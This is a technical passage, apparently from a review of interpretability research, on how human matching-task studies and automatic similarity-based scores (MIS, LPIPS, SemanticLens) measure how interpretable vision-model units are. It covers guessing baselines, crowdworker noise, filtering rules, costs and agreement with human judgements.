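Which model ranks higher therefore depends on how raters use the minimal images, which the control doesn't show. In any case, both differences are too small to support a ranking. The raw scores differ by 3 points, which is within the estimated margin of about 4.5 points for any two models in the 2023 study. Subtracting the baselines appears to reverse the order, with a difference of 3.4 points, but uncertainty in the two baselines widens the margin to about 5.4 points if the errors are independent.

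The difference between the baselines is better supported. Their confidence intervals don't overlap, although the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow because they treat all trials as independent. Colin and colleagues have good evidence that guessing levels can differ between models, but not that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret than ResNet-50.

### Whether elimination is a flaw

A rater who uses the minimal images to predict a unit's activation has learned something true about it, although Colin and colleagues treat such elimination as a shortcut that raters take instead of interpreting the unit. The minimal images show what the unit responds to least. Borowski and colleagues included them for this reason and found that they helped.

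Zimmermann and colleagues later wrote the task as a formula, in which the role of the minimal images is easy to see. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the maximal and minimal references, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the strongly and weakly activating query images, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity between a query image and a set of references. After reordering the terms of Zimmermann and colleagues, the evidence for the correct answer is

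$$\big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^-,E^+)\big] + \big[s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-)\big]$$

The first bracket is large when the right answer looks more like the maximal references than the wrong answer does. The second is large when the wrong answer looks more like the minimal references than the right answer does, which lets a participant choose by elimination. Both brackets count equally, so in this version of the task elimination is a legitimate strategy that supplies half of the evidence.

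The case against elimination depends on what one wants to know. People usually study a unit to find out what it detects, and "not corn" is a very incomplete answer. There is also a more technical reason to care less about the bottom of the range. The experiments read a convolutional unit's activation before negative values become zero. If a unit's output at some position is −1 for one photograph and −5 for another, the next layer receives zero both times. Minimal images can therefore teach a rater about differences that the rest of the network never uses. (This applies only to layers where that step follows directly.)

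The right baseline depends on what counts as the explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. If the explanation is all the reference images, the baseline is accuracy with no references. That is close to 50%, at least for GoogLeNet, so the photographs in the first laboratory experiment raised accuracy by about 42 percentage points. If the explanation is only the maximal images, the minimal ones should stay on the screen in both conditions, as in the control by Colin and colleagues.

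Even then, the control may not measure exactly what the minimal images contribute in a normal trial. Nine mid-ranked photographs have no common theme, and looking for one could distract raters from the useful images on the other side. In a normal trial, the two sets can also clarify each other. For example, round objects on one side and angular ones on the other suggest that shape matters, when either set alone might not. Researchers could separate these effects by adding a condition with only minimal references and another with only maximal ones.

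### Which comparisons hold up

The comparison between photographs and synthetic images on the same model is the most reliable. If both have the same baseline, correcting for guessing can't change which scores higher. The baselines may differ slightly, because each condition used its own kind of minimal image, and a weakly activating photograph is probably easier to match to other photographs than to synthetic images. But in the second laboratory experiment, photographs also did better when participants saw only maximal references and so couldn't answer by elimination. Elimination may therefore have widened the gap, but it can't be the whole cause.

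Comparisons between units are less secure. A baseline of 60% is an average, and the baseline could vary widely between units. For example, raters would score 60% if elimination always worked for a fifth of the units and they had to guess on the rest. Some units might then have perfect scores only because of their minimal images. This doubt doesn't apply to low scores. For units with high scores, the harder versions of the task are a useful second test. Elimination should also be less effective in those versions, because the weakly activating query image no longer comes from the same extreme as the minimal references.

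The scores support only coarse comparisons between models. If two models both score 80%, but one has a baseline of 60% and the other 53.6%, correcting for guessing gives 0.50 and 0.57. This gap equals about 3.4 points on a scale where guessing gives 50%. Many of the differences between the nine models are about that size, so the models' exact order means little. The gap is also well below the ten points that Zimmermann and colleagues considered practically relevant.

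The main result of the 2023 study therefore holds in a weaker form. Unless the other seven models have much more extreme baselines than these two, elimination is unlikely to hide a large improvement in the newer models. It could easily hide a small improvement, or make it look as if there were a small decline. To detect such small differences with the matching task, researchers would need a baseline for every model, and preferably for every unit. Colin and colleagues instead switched to tasks in which people point to a feature or describe it, so there is no wrong option to eliminate.

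## Noise and cost of human answers

Small differences between models or units are also hard to measure because every score is based on a limited number of human answers. In the nine-model study, Zimmermann and colleagues collected 30 usable answers per unit for each kind of reference image. More answers would have given more precise scores, but the researchers had to pay for each one.

### How precise one unit's score is

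Suppose people would choose correctly in 80% of a unit's trials if one could ask them indefinitely. Call this the unit's true score $s$. A score measured from $n$ independent answers then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{30}} \approx 0.073$$

With 30 answers, a unit whose true score is 0.80 could easily get a measured score anywhere from 0.66 to 0.94, a 95% interval of about ±0.14. The uncertainty is larger when comparing two units. If people get 24 of 30 answers right for one unit and 27 of 30 for another, the scores differ by 0.10, but the margin on that difference is about ±0.18.

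When they planned the study, Zimmermann and colleagues accepted a standard error of up to 0.1 per unit. With 30 answers, the standard error is at most 0.091, which it reaches when the true score is 0.5. Their main aim was to compare models, and errors in single units partly cancel out in a model's average.

The formula assumes that the 30 answers are independent, so it slightly underestimates the standard error. The answers come from ten trials with three workers each, and if the photographs in one trial are misleading, all three workers will tend to get it wrong. If the correlation between two answers to the same trial is 0.2, for example, the standard error rises from 0.073 to about 0.086.

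### The noise ceiling

The noise in the scores also limits how well any automatic measure can match them. Imagine a program that knew every unit's true score exactly. Its correlation with the measured scores would still be less than 1. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true scores across units and $v$ is the average of $s(1-s)$, the highest possible correlation is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v/n}}$$

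This limit is called the noise ceiling. In their 2024 paper on automatic scoring, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated it for the IMI data. They simulated each answer as the toss of a weighted coin, with 30 tosses per unit, and repeated this 1,000 times. The estimated ceiling was about 0.82.

If the true scores have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.10, $v$ is $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.10^2 = 0.15$, and the formula again gives an $r_{\max}$ of $\sqrt{0.01/0.015} \approx 0.82$. The table shows how the ceiling would change with the number of answers under these assumptions.

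| Answers per unit | Standard error at a true score of 0.8 | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.126 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.073 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.93 |
| 300 | 0.023 | 0.98 |

The ceiling of 0.82 is an estimate, because the simulation treats the measured scores as the true ones. Testing more units with 30 answers each would not raise it, but it would give a more precise estimate of how well a program's predictions match the human scores. The ceiling applies only to single units; averages over a whole model contain much less noise, so their correlations can be far higher than 0.82.

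### Removing inattentive workers

Collecting more answers reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't correct for people who aren't paying attention. If a share $g$ of the answers are guesses between two options, a true score of $s$ becomes an average of $(1-g)s + g/2$. With 10% guesses, a unit with a true score of 0.90 scores 0.86 on average.

For this reason, Zimmermann and colleagues admitted only experienced Mechanical Turk workers to the nine-model study. Workers needed at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99% or higher. They also had to live in one of six mainly English-speaking countries, partly so that they would understand the instructions and partly because the researchers thought it unethical to recruit where the study would pay unreasonably more than other work.

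The researchers then rejected a session if the worker

- needed more than three attempts at the practice trials,
- read the instructions for less than 15 seconds,
- got more than one of the five catch trials wrong,
- finished in less than 135 seconds or took more than 2,500 seconds, or
- chose the query image in the same position in more than 90% of trials.

Each worker was supposed to take part only once, so that nobody had more practice than the others. A technical problem let some take part again. The researchers excluded these workers' data and recruited replacements.

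These rules remove nearly all workers who guess throughout. Such a worker has a 19% chance of getting at least four of five catch trials right and, if they learn nothing from the feedback, about a 9% chance of getting five practice trials right in one of three attempts. The chance of passing both checks is under 2%. Workers who lose interest later are harder to detect. Someone who understands the task but guesses in half of the trials still passes the catch trials 63% of the time.

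Of the 133,310 responses in IMI, 76,000 passed every check. The researchers rejected 10,570 of the other 57,310 only because the worker had taken part more than once. Excluding those, 62% passed. The other studies kept a larger share of their participants. The occlusion study by Zimmermann and colleagues used 323 workers to fill the 250 places in its analysis. For the 2026 study of six newer models, Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people through Prolific and kept 377. Participants had to get at least four of six practice trials and all four catch trials right, and finish in a time within three standard deviations of the mean. The studies differ in platform, task and rules, so these shares don't show which group of workers was more careful.

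### What the filtering does to the scores

Rejecting this many responses can change the results considerably. Suppose the accepted workers are right in 80% of trials, and everyone who failed a check for reasons other than repeat participation was only guessing. Keeping those responses would have lowered the average to about 69%. The real effect is probably smaller, because some rejected workers must have answered some trials seriously.

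The filtered score is usually more useful, because the aim is to find out whether the images help someone who looks at them, and random clicks provide no evidence of that. But the practice and catch trials test ability as well as attention. A worker who tries hard but can't match the pictures may fail them, so the filtered score probably describes people who are somewhat better than average at this kind of task.

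Comparisons between conditions are more at risk of bias from excluding people who fail the practice trials. In the nine-model study, people in the synthetic condition practised with synthetic images, which are harder to use. If more of them failed than in the photograph condition, those who remained would be more strongly selected, and the measured advantage of photographs would be too small. In the occlusion study, workers without reference images didn't have to pass the practice trials. The removal of weaker workers from the other conditions could therefore account for part of the seven-point improvement with references.

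At least none of these rules depends on whether the worker answered the main trials correctly, whereas Fel and colleagues excluded people who scored below chance. IMI includes the rejected responses, so other researchers can apply stricter or looser rules and see how much the results change.

### What agreement between raters can reveal

An average score doesn't show whether people make the same mistakes. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of this. It works like the measure of error consistency in the nine-model study, except that $c$ is the share of trials in which two people make the same choice. With two options that people choose equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so $\kappa = 2c - 1$.

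The occlusion study is suited to this kind of analysis because five workers answered each set of query images in each condition. With reference images, workers were right in about 67% of trials. Quite different behaviour could produce this score:

| How raters reach 67% | Trials with the same choice | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Every trial is equally hard, and errors are random | 56% | 0.12 |
| Everyone knows the answer in the same 34% of trials and guesses in the rest | 67% | 0.34 |
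| Everyone follows one rule that is right in 67% of trials | 100% | 1 |

If people answer independently, agreement at this level of accuracy can exceed 67% (a kappa of 0.34) only if most people choose the wrong copy in some trials. A kappa of 0.40, for example, corresponds to the same choice in 70% of trials and would suggest a shared but mistaken strategy.

The unit with a below-chance score and the workers' apparent preference for eye-catching regions also suggest such strategies. People may agree because they all find the same part of a photograph interesting, so high agreement isn't evidence that they understand a unit.

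Agreement between participants also affects how best to spend money. If people tend to respond to a trial in the same way, a fourth or fifth answer to it adds little, and researchers learn more about the unit from a new trial with different photographs.

### What the answers cost

Zimmermann and colleagues paid 2.79 USD per session, based on a target of 15 USD an hour. Each session had 40 main trials, so each answer cost about 7 cents in wages. The full cost was higher because Amazon charged a fee and the researchers also paid workers whose responses they rejected.

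One estimate is that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around 25,000 USD, or about 12 cents per response. This may be too low, because the nine-model study cost around 12,000 USD, or nearly 16 cents for each of the 76,000 responses that passed the checks. At that rate, testing GoogLeNet alone would cost about 33,000 USD.

Computing is cheap compared with collecting human answers. Generating the synthetic images for seven models took 25 graphics cards 12 to 24 hours per model, but the electricity cost about 300 USD.

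Human tests are too expensive for large comparisons. In the 2024 paper, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing more than 70 million units in 835 models would cost over one billion USD. They seem to have divided the cost of the nine-model study by its 767 units, which gives almost 16 USD per unit. But that study tested many units under several conditions. Testing with photographs alone takes 30 answers per unit at 12 cents each, which comes to 3.60 USD per unit and about 250 million USD in total. That is a quarter of their estimate, but still far beyond any research budget.

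Greater precision is expensive too. To raise the noise ceiling from 0.82 to 0.93, researchers would need about 100 answers per unit, which would cost 12 USD per unit at the same rate.

### More units or more answers per unit

Researchers who only want a model's average score can save money by asking fewer questions about each unit. With $K$ randomly drawn units and $n$ answers for each, the standard error of the average is

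$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{v}{nK}}$$

Collecting more answers per unit shrinks only the second term. The first term reflects the chance that the sample contains unusually easy or hard units, and only a larger sample of units reduces it. The table again assumes that the units' true scores have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Units | Answers per unit | Total answers | Standard error of the average |
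|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 30 | 2,520 | 0.013 |
| 84 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.011 |
| 900 | 1 | 900 | 0.013 |
| 2,520 | 1 | 2,520 | 0.008 |

Asking one question about each of 900 units thus gives about the same precision as the design of the nine-model study, at roughly a third of the cost. But a single answer provides almost no information about the unit it concerns. If Zimmermann and colleagues had collected IMI this way, it could not have been used to test automatic scores for single units.

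Colin and colleagues tested the same trade-off in a pilot before their main experiments. They collected judgements on 80 DINOv2 neurons, and the average score was 0.5555. They then simulated cheaper designs by drawing a subset of this data 200 times per design and measuring how much the average score varied.

| Simulated design | Average score ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 10 neurons, all their answers | 0.5586 ± 0.0291 |
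| 30 neurons, all their answers | 0.5541 ± 0.0142 |
| 60 neurons, all their answers | 0.5552 ± 0.0057 |
| 80 neurons, 1 image, 1 trial | 0.5475 ± 0.0376 |
| 80 neurons, 1 image, 3 trials | 0.5484 ± 0.0278 |
| 80 neurons, 10 images, 1 trial | 0.5509 ± 0.0083 |

They conclude that covering many features matters more than repeating the question for each one. The conclusion is sound, but the pilot supports it less directly than they suggest. They describe the comparison as having a fixed budget, although the designs need very different numbers of answers. For instance, they report that 30 neurons give a more stable average than three trials on a single image for all 80, but the first design uses more than 300 answers and the second only 240.

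The value for 60 neurons also looks too low. The three results for smaller samples fit a standard deviation of about 0.10 between neurons if each sample was drawn without repeats. Sixty neurons drawn this way are three quarters of the whole pool, so their average can't differ much from the pool's. If the 60 neurons were used to estimate the average for a model with thousands of neurons, the standard error would be about 0.013, more than twice the listed value.

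In the main experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore asked people to point to features in 1,677 trials per model, covering between 545 and 1,305 different features. Each participant received 2.95 USD, which for about 440 people comes to roughly 1,300 USD before platform fees, or 10 cents per analyzed response. The price per answer is similar to that in the nine-model study, so most of the saving comes from asking fewer questions about each feature.

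### Choosing which images raters see

Researchers can also save money by choosing the images more carefully. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this. The method rates text explanations, such as the claim that a neuron responds to lizards, by measuring how closely the presence of lizards in an image correlates with the neuron's activation. It doesn't apply to the matching task.

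Computing the activations costs almost nothing, but people have to label which images contain a concept, such as a lizard. Three raters for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would cost 600 USD per explanation. A small random sample would probably miss the concept, because most concepts are rare. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a lizard, a random sample of 90 has only a 9% chance of including one.

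The method instead selects images that are likely to be informative:

1. Run all 50,000 images through the network and record the neuron's activation $a_i$ for each image $i$.
2. Let SigLIP, a model that compares images with text, estimate how likely each image is to show a lizard. Call this estimate $c_i$.
3. Rescale both sets of numbers to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written $\bar a_i$ and $\bar c_i$. Then draw 90 images with probabilities $q_i \propto |\bar a_i \bar c_i + 0.001|$. Images that contribute most to the correlation, such as lizard photographs with a high activation, are the most likely to appear. The small constant gives the others a chance.
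4. Show the images to two raters each, 15 at a time, and ask them to select the ones with a lizard.
5. Combine the two ratings and SigLIP's estimate into a probability $h_i$ that the image really shows a lizard.
6. Compute the correlation from the 90 images, but give each image a weight of $(1/50{,}000)/q_i$. An image that was 100 times as likely to be drawn as in a random sample counts only a hundredth as much, which corrects for the uneven selection.

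The fifth step deals with mistakes by the raters. In a test with known answers, Oikarinen and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk workers were wrong about 13% of the time. For a rare concept this is a serious problem. If one worker labelled all 50,000 images, about 6,500 false lizards would swamp the 50 real ones. The method therefore uses Bayes' rule. If $y$ of $r$ raters say yes, each is wrong with probability $\eta = 0.13$, and SigLIP's estimate is $\pi_i$, then

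$$h_i = \frac{\pi_i (1-\eta)^y \eta^{r-y}}{\pi_i (1-\eta)^y \eta^{r-y} + (1-\pi_i)\, \eta^y (1-\eta)^{r-y}}$$

If SigLIP gives an image a 1% chance of showing a lizard, two yes votes raise this to only 31%. If it gives another image a 50% chance, two yes votes raise this to 98%. A majority vote would count both images as lizards.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the method in simulations and in a small study with real workers. Choosing the images this way required about 30 times fewer of them than random sampling for the same accuracy, and the better combination of ratings saved another factor of about five. An evaluation with 90 images and two raters costs 0.72 USD, and the researchers expect its estimate of the correlation to be off by about 12% on average.

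They then rated five explanation methods on 100 neurons from each of two models. These 1,000 evaluations cost 720 USD, compared with an estimated 108,000 USD without the two improvements. (The larger figure is the price of the same accuracy with random images and simpler voting. Labelling every image would have cost about 600,000 USD.)

The size of the saving is uncertain because the small study covered only five neurons, which the researchers had selected for their clear concepts. Raters would probably make more mistakes on neurons with vaguer concepts. SigLIP also influences both the choice of images and the final ratings, so the result is not purely human judgement. This could favour the winning method, Linear Explanations, which uses SigLIP to write its explanations. That method still came first for both models when the researchers replaced SigLIP's estimates in the fifth step with a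 fixed 1%, but SigLIP still guided the choice of images.

The matching task has no text for SigLIP to compare with images, so researchers can't adopt the whole procedure. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried a version that selects images by activation alone. It was less efficient than the full method but much better than random sampling. A similar version could help researchers test people's predictions across a unit's whole range of activations, including the moderate ones that the matching task leaves out.

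## Replacing the rater with an image-similarity model

In the matching task, a rater mostly has to judge which query image looks more like which set of references. Programs can also estimate how alike two images look, and they cost far less than people, so researchers have tried replacing the rater with a program.

### An early attempt with LPIPS

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used a similarity measure called LPIPS. It runs two images through an image classifier, compares the feature maps at several layers and combines the differences using learned weights. Their simulated rater compares each query image $q$ with the nine maximal references $e_1, \dots, e_9$ and picks the one with the larger value of

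$$\max_{k=1,\dots,9} \operatorname{sim}(q, e_k)$$

The simulated rater can therefore choose a query image because it closely resembles a single reference, regardless of the other eight. It doesn't use the minimal references, so it can't answer by elimination as people sometimes do.

Klindt and colleagues compared the program's choices with the human answers for ResNet-50 in IMI. They measured agreement by the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was highest in the earlier layers, where the AUC reached 0.71. They call this a good match, but it is closer to guessing than to perfect agreement. The weaker results in later layers may arise because units there respond to objects that look quite different from one photograph to the next.

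The simulated rater also often answered every trial correctly, so it could not separate good units from better ones. Klindt and colleagues therefore mainly used a simpler index, the average similarity between the five images that activate a unit most strongly. They then clustered a layer's activation vectors and treated each cluster as a direction. These directions scored higher than single neurons, both in an artificial network and in recordings from the visual areas of monkeys and humans.

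The evidence for the clusters' advantage over neurons comes only from automatic measures. The researchers had checked LPIPS against human answers only for single units. They also found a gap between the two in untrained networks. Images that produce similar activations in an early layer tend to look alike anyway, so part of the advantage probably comes from the clustering itself.

### How the machine interpretability score works

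Klindt then worked with Zimmermann and Brendel on the machine interpretability score (MIS), which they presented in 2024. It replaces LPIPS with DreamSim, a newer measure built from several vision models fine-tuned on human judgements of image similarity. For two images, DreamSim outputs a cosine similarity $f$ between −1 and 1.

The calculation uses both sets of references, $E^+$ and $E^-$. It starts with the average similarity between a query image and the nine images in a set:

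$$s(q, E) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{e \in E} f(q, e)$$

Averaging penalizes references with no common theme. Suppose a unit responds to cats and cars, and its references show five cats and four cars. If a query image of a car has a similarity of 0.6 to each car and 0.2 to each cat, the largest similarity is 0.6, but the average is about 0.38.

For each query image, the next step measures how much more it resembles the maximal references than the minimal ones:

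$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-), \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)$$

The program should choose $q^+$ if $\Delta_+$ is larger than $\Delta_-$. Instead of recording a right or wrong answer, the score turns the difference into a probability of answering correctly:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If both query images fit the references equally well, $p$ is 0.5. A narrow win counts for less than a clear one, so the score can still distinguish between two units for which the program always prefers the right image. The MIS is the average of $p$ over 20 trials with different photographs:

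$$\text{MIS} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} p_i$$

Here is one trial with invented similarities:

| Query image | Similarity to maximal references | Similarity to minimal references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Weakly activating | 0.28 | 0.36 | −0.08 |

The two differences are 0.28 apart. Zimmermann and colleagues give $\alpha$ as 0.16, so $p$ is $\sigma(0.045)$, or 0.51. That is hardly better than guessing, although the program's scores clearly favor the correct image.

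The printed formula can't have produced the published scores. With cosine similarities, $\Delta_+ - \Delta_-$ is at most 4, so if $\alpha = 0.16$, no unit could score above $\sigma(0.64)$, about 0.65. Yet the paper reports averages of 0.99 for some groups of units. An earlier workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), contains the same formula and the same value of $\alpha$.

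The researchers most likely divided by 0.16 instead of multiplying by it. The example then gives $\sigma(0.28/0.16) = \sigma(1.75)$, or 0.85. If 15 of a unit's trials had this result and the wrong image scored slightly higher in the other five, with a difference of −0.04 and a $p$ of 0.44, the unit's MIS would be 0.75.

The researchers fitted only one number, $\alpha$. They used a random 5% of the units in IMI (about 38) to choose a value that made the scores cover about the same range as the human ones. Changing $\alpha$ mostly stretches or compresses the scores without reordering the units much, so it can't account for a close match between the human and machine rankings.

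Most of the computation is running ImageNet's training photographs through the network once to find the extreme images. The program can store DreamSim's description of each photograph and reuse it for every unit. Scoring all the units of one model took on average less than an hour on a graphics card, and scoring 835 models took about 1,000 hours.

### Agreement with existing human scores

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the MIS with the human scores in IMI, using photographs as references. The Pearson correlation was 0.98 for model averages and 0.80 for single units. The second figure is close to the estimated noise ceiling of 0.82, so these data can hardly show that another measure is better. The researchers note that detecting further improvements might require more human answers.

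The correlation between model averages looks more impressive, but it says less about the quality of the measure. The researchers repeated the comparison with LPIPS and with DISTS, another older similarity measure:

| Similarity measure | Correlation between model averages | Correlation between units |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |

LPIPS predicts human scores for single units poorly, but it predicts the model averages as well as DreamSim does. One reason is that errors on single units partly cancel out in an average. Another is that the comparison has 14 data points for nine models, because two of the models appear in several settings, apparently the easier and harder versions of the task from 2023. People score much lower on the harder versions, and a program will too, because the query images resemble the references less. This difference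 in difficulty alone could produce a high correlation, even if the program ranked the nine models poorly on the standard task.

With synthetic images as references, the correlation between model averages was 0.95, although the researchers had not adjusted any settings for these images. They also show examples where the MIS was clearly too high or too low, including a unit of the CLIP transformer that people found harder than predicted.

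### A test on new units

Because a measure can fit existing data and still fail on new cases, Zimmermann and colleagues computed the MIS for all the GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 units that people had not yet judged. They took the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from each network. The high-scoring units had an average MIS of 0.99 in both networks, while the low-scoring ones averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. The team then recruited 236 people on Mechanical Turk to do the matching task.

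People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores, and the random units from IMI fell in between. The differences were significant, and the human averages were close to the predicted ones. Across the new units, the correlation between human and machine scores was 0.85. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.80, because choosing units from the two extremes tends to raise a correlation.

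The experiment shows that the MIS can find very easy and very hard units in advance, so a person who wants to study a network by hand could use it to decide where to start. The researchers call the experiment a causal intervention, but they selected units without changing any, so it doesn't show that making a unit's reference images more alike would make the unit easier to understand.

### Scores for 835 models

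Because they no longer needed human answers, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units across 835 models. Nearly all of the models came from timm, a public library of vision models, and all were trained at least partly on ImageNet. As in the human study, they left out the first and last layers.

The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. This range is only slightly wider than the ten-point difference that the 2023 study treated as practically relevant, and most pairs of models differ by much less.

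More accurate models tended to have lower MIS scores. The paper's text gives a Pearson correlation of −0.5 and its chart gives −0.54, so accuracy accounts for between a quarter and a third of the variation. Some models still do well on both. For example, a version of ResNet-50 classifies 81.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly and has an average MIS of 0.901, only slightly below the 0.908 of GoogLeNet, which classifies 69.2% correctly.

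Many of the 835 models are also closely related, including more than a dozen versions of ResNet-50 with different training. They therefore provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, but comparing related models could help isolate the effects of model size or training data.

Most of the difference between models comes from their least interpretable units. The best units score about 0.95 in almost every model, but the score at the 5th percentile varies much more. In the models with the widest spread, the scores form two groups, one similar to the scores of units in other models and one just above 0.5. If the good units average 0.90 and the poor ones 0.55, a model with 10% poor units averages 0.865. About 29% poor units would lower the average to 0.80, the bottom of the ranking.

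The four models with the widest spread are ResMLP and gMixer networks, unusual models that use simple layers to exchange information between different parts of the image. Three of the four hard units that Zimmermann and colleagues show come from such layers, where a unit may represent a place in the image instead of a visual pattern. If so, a low score partly reflects the choice of what to count as a unit.

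### Layer type, depth and width

The type of layer made a small difference. Linear layers scored highest, followed by convolutions, and both usually scored higher than normalization layers. This supports the suspicion that the choice of layers favoured GoogLeNet in the human study.

Scores started high in the earliest layers, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily, and dropped again in the last tenth. Within a model, wider layers tended to score higher, as the superposition hypothesis would predict.

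These trends look stronger in the main charts than they are for individual layers. The researchers sorted the layers into bins by depth or width, averaged the scores in each bin and correlated the averages. An appendix also gives the correlations without binning:

| Property | Layer type | Bin averages | Individual layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Convolutional and linear | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Depth | Batch normalization | 0.77 | 0.33 |
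| Depth | Layer normalization | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Depth | Group normalization | −0.19 | −0.08 |
| Width | Convolutional and linear | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Width | Batch normalization | 0.41 | 0.06 |

Width accounts for only about 7% of the variation between convolutional and linear layers (0.26 squared). The researchers acknowledge that some of this may be an effect of depth, since wide layers also tend to come later in a network. They still take the result as a hint that widening a model could make it more interpretable. The evidence for this is weak, especially since people found no practically relevant difference between ResNet-50 and its wider version.

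### How scores change during training

Zimmermann and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, and computed its average MIS after each epoch. The score jumped to about 0.93 after the first epoch and then declined for the rest of training, while accuracy kept improving. Almost all the initial jump came from the later layers.

They suggest that the network first learns detectors for simple features such as colours and shapes. A detector for blue, for example, helps a little with recognizing fish. Further training would then replace these simple detectors with more complex ones that are harder to understand. This explanation fits the pictures for some of the units whose scores fell most. Those pictures show obvious visual features after the first epoch and less clear themes at the end of training.

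Unlike the comparison of 835 models, this result comes from a single training run, so differences in architecture or training data can't explain why the score fell as accuracy rose. But it covers only one network and training recipe, and no people judged the units at different stages of training.

### Whether the score is fair to every model

The average for each of the 835 models covers tens of thousands of units, so sampling noise is negligible, but averaging would not remove a systematic error. If the scores from DreamSim were 0.03 too high for the units of one architecture, the error would be more than a quarter of the difference between the best and worst models.

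Such an error could arise because DreamSim consists of vision models, some with CLIP-style training. If a CLIP unit groups photographs by a property that DreamSim also detects but people don't notice, the unit will get a high MIS and a low human score. There is no sign of a large bias of this kind. The CLIP transformer had the lowest average MIS of the nine models in the human study, and the older similarity measures, which use different networks, also gave model averages close to the human ones.

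However, the human evidence covers a narrow range of models. The data for setting $\alpha$ and for the main validation came from IMI, and the new experiment used two networks already in IMI. These tests don't show whether the MIS predicts human answers for a type of network outside the original nine, such as ResMLP. All the photographs also came from ImageNet.

Even a perfect prediction of the human score would have the matching task's weaknesses, including its extreme query images and the possibility of scoring well by elimination. But the program can easily repeat the test at other difficulties. When Zimmermann and colleagues took the query images from the 2nd and 98th percentiles, scores fell considerably. GoogLeNet still ranked first among the nine models, but ResNet-50 fell from third place to sixth.

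### The user study for SemanticLens

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, a separate group (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) tested a different set of automatic measures on people. Their tool collects the images that most strongly activate each neuron, crops them to the relevant region where possible, and passes them through a model such as CLIP. The model turns each image into a vector $v_j$, and images with similar content should get similar vectors.

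Their clarity measure is the average similarity between all pairs of a neuron's $n$ images:

$$I_{\text{clarity}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j \neq k} \cos(v_j, v_k)$$

This measure is close to Klindt and colleagues' index but uses a newer model to judge similarity. To measure polysemanticity, the tool splits the images into two clusters and calculates how different their average vectors are. A neuron that responds to cats and cars should score high, because one cluster would contain the cats and the other the cars. A third measure compares the average vectors of two neurons to see whether they respond to similar things.

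Dreyer and colleagues recruited more than 218 people on Mechanical Turk and ran a separate study for each measure. The computed values correlated with human judgements at above 0.74, and newer, more capable CLIP models tended to agree better with people. In another exercise, participants saw images for three concepts and had to find the odd one out, and the automatic measures often did better than they did. The researchers note that these workers have an incentive to finish quickly, so their weaker performance may reflect low effort more than the limits of human judgement.

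The study independently supports using image similarity to estimate how people perceive a unit's images. It doesn't directly support the MIS, because clarity is about whether the images share a theme, while people in the matching task have to predict activations.

The two approaches also give different results about which models are easier to understand. In SemanticLens, a more extensively trained and more accurate ResNet-50 had clearer neurons than the standard version, whereas the MIS fell during training and tended to be lower for more accurate models. One likely reason is that Dreyer and colleagues scored only the penultimate layer, while the MIS averages covered nearly the whole network. Longer training might make the last layers more class-specific and the earlier ones harder to interpret.

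Human data don't settle this. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports no correlation between human-measured interpretability and performance on any benchmark it examined. But with six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.81 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed one as strong as the −0.54 found with the MIS.

### Training a model to score well

The main attraction of an automatic measure is that researchers could train models to score higher on it. The MIS can't yet be used this way because it depends on sorting photographs by activation, and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. Zimmermann and colleagues propose looking for a smooth approximation. They also warn that such training could produce models that score very well on the measure but whose decisions are still hard to understand.

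Their own results suggest how this might happen. The ResNet-50 scored highest after one epoch, when it was still a poor classifier, so optimizing strongly for a high MIS could favour units that detect colours and basic shapes. People would match the pictures easily but learn little about how the network recognizes a dog. A network could also learn to group images that DreamSim rates as similar but whose grouping seems arbitrary to people.

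A third possibility is to switch off the units that are hard to interpret. The MIS excludes units whose activation is practically constant over the training set, so switching off a hard unit raises the model's average without making any other unit clearer. Such constant units already make up more than 5% of the total in 22 of the 835 models. Anyone who trains for a high MIS would need to report how many units were excluded.

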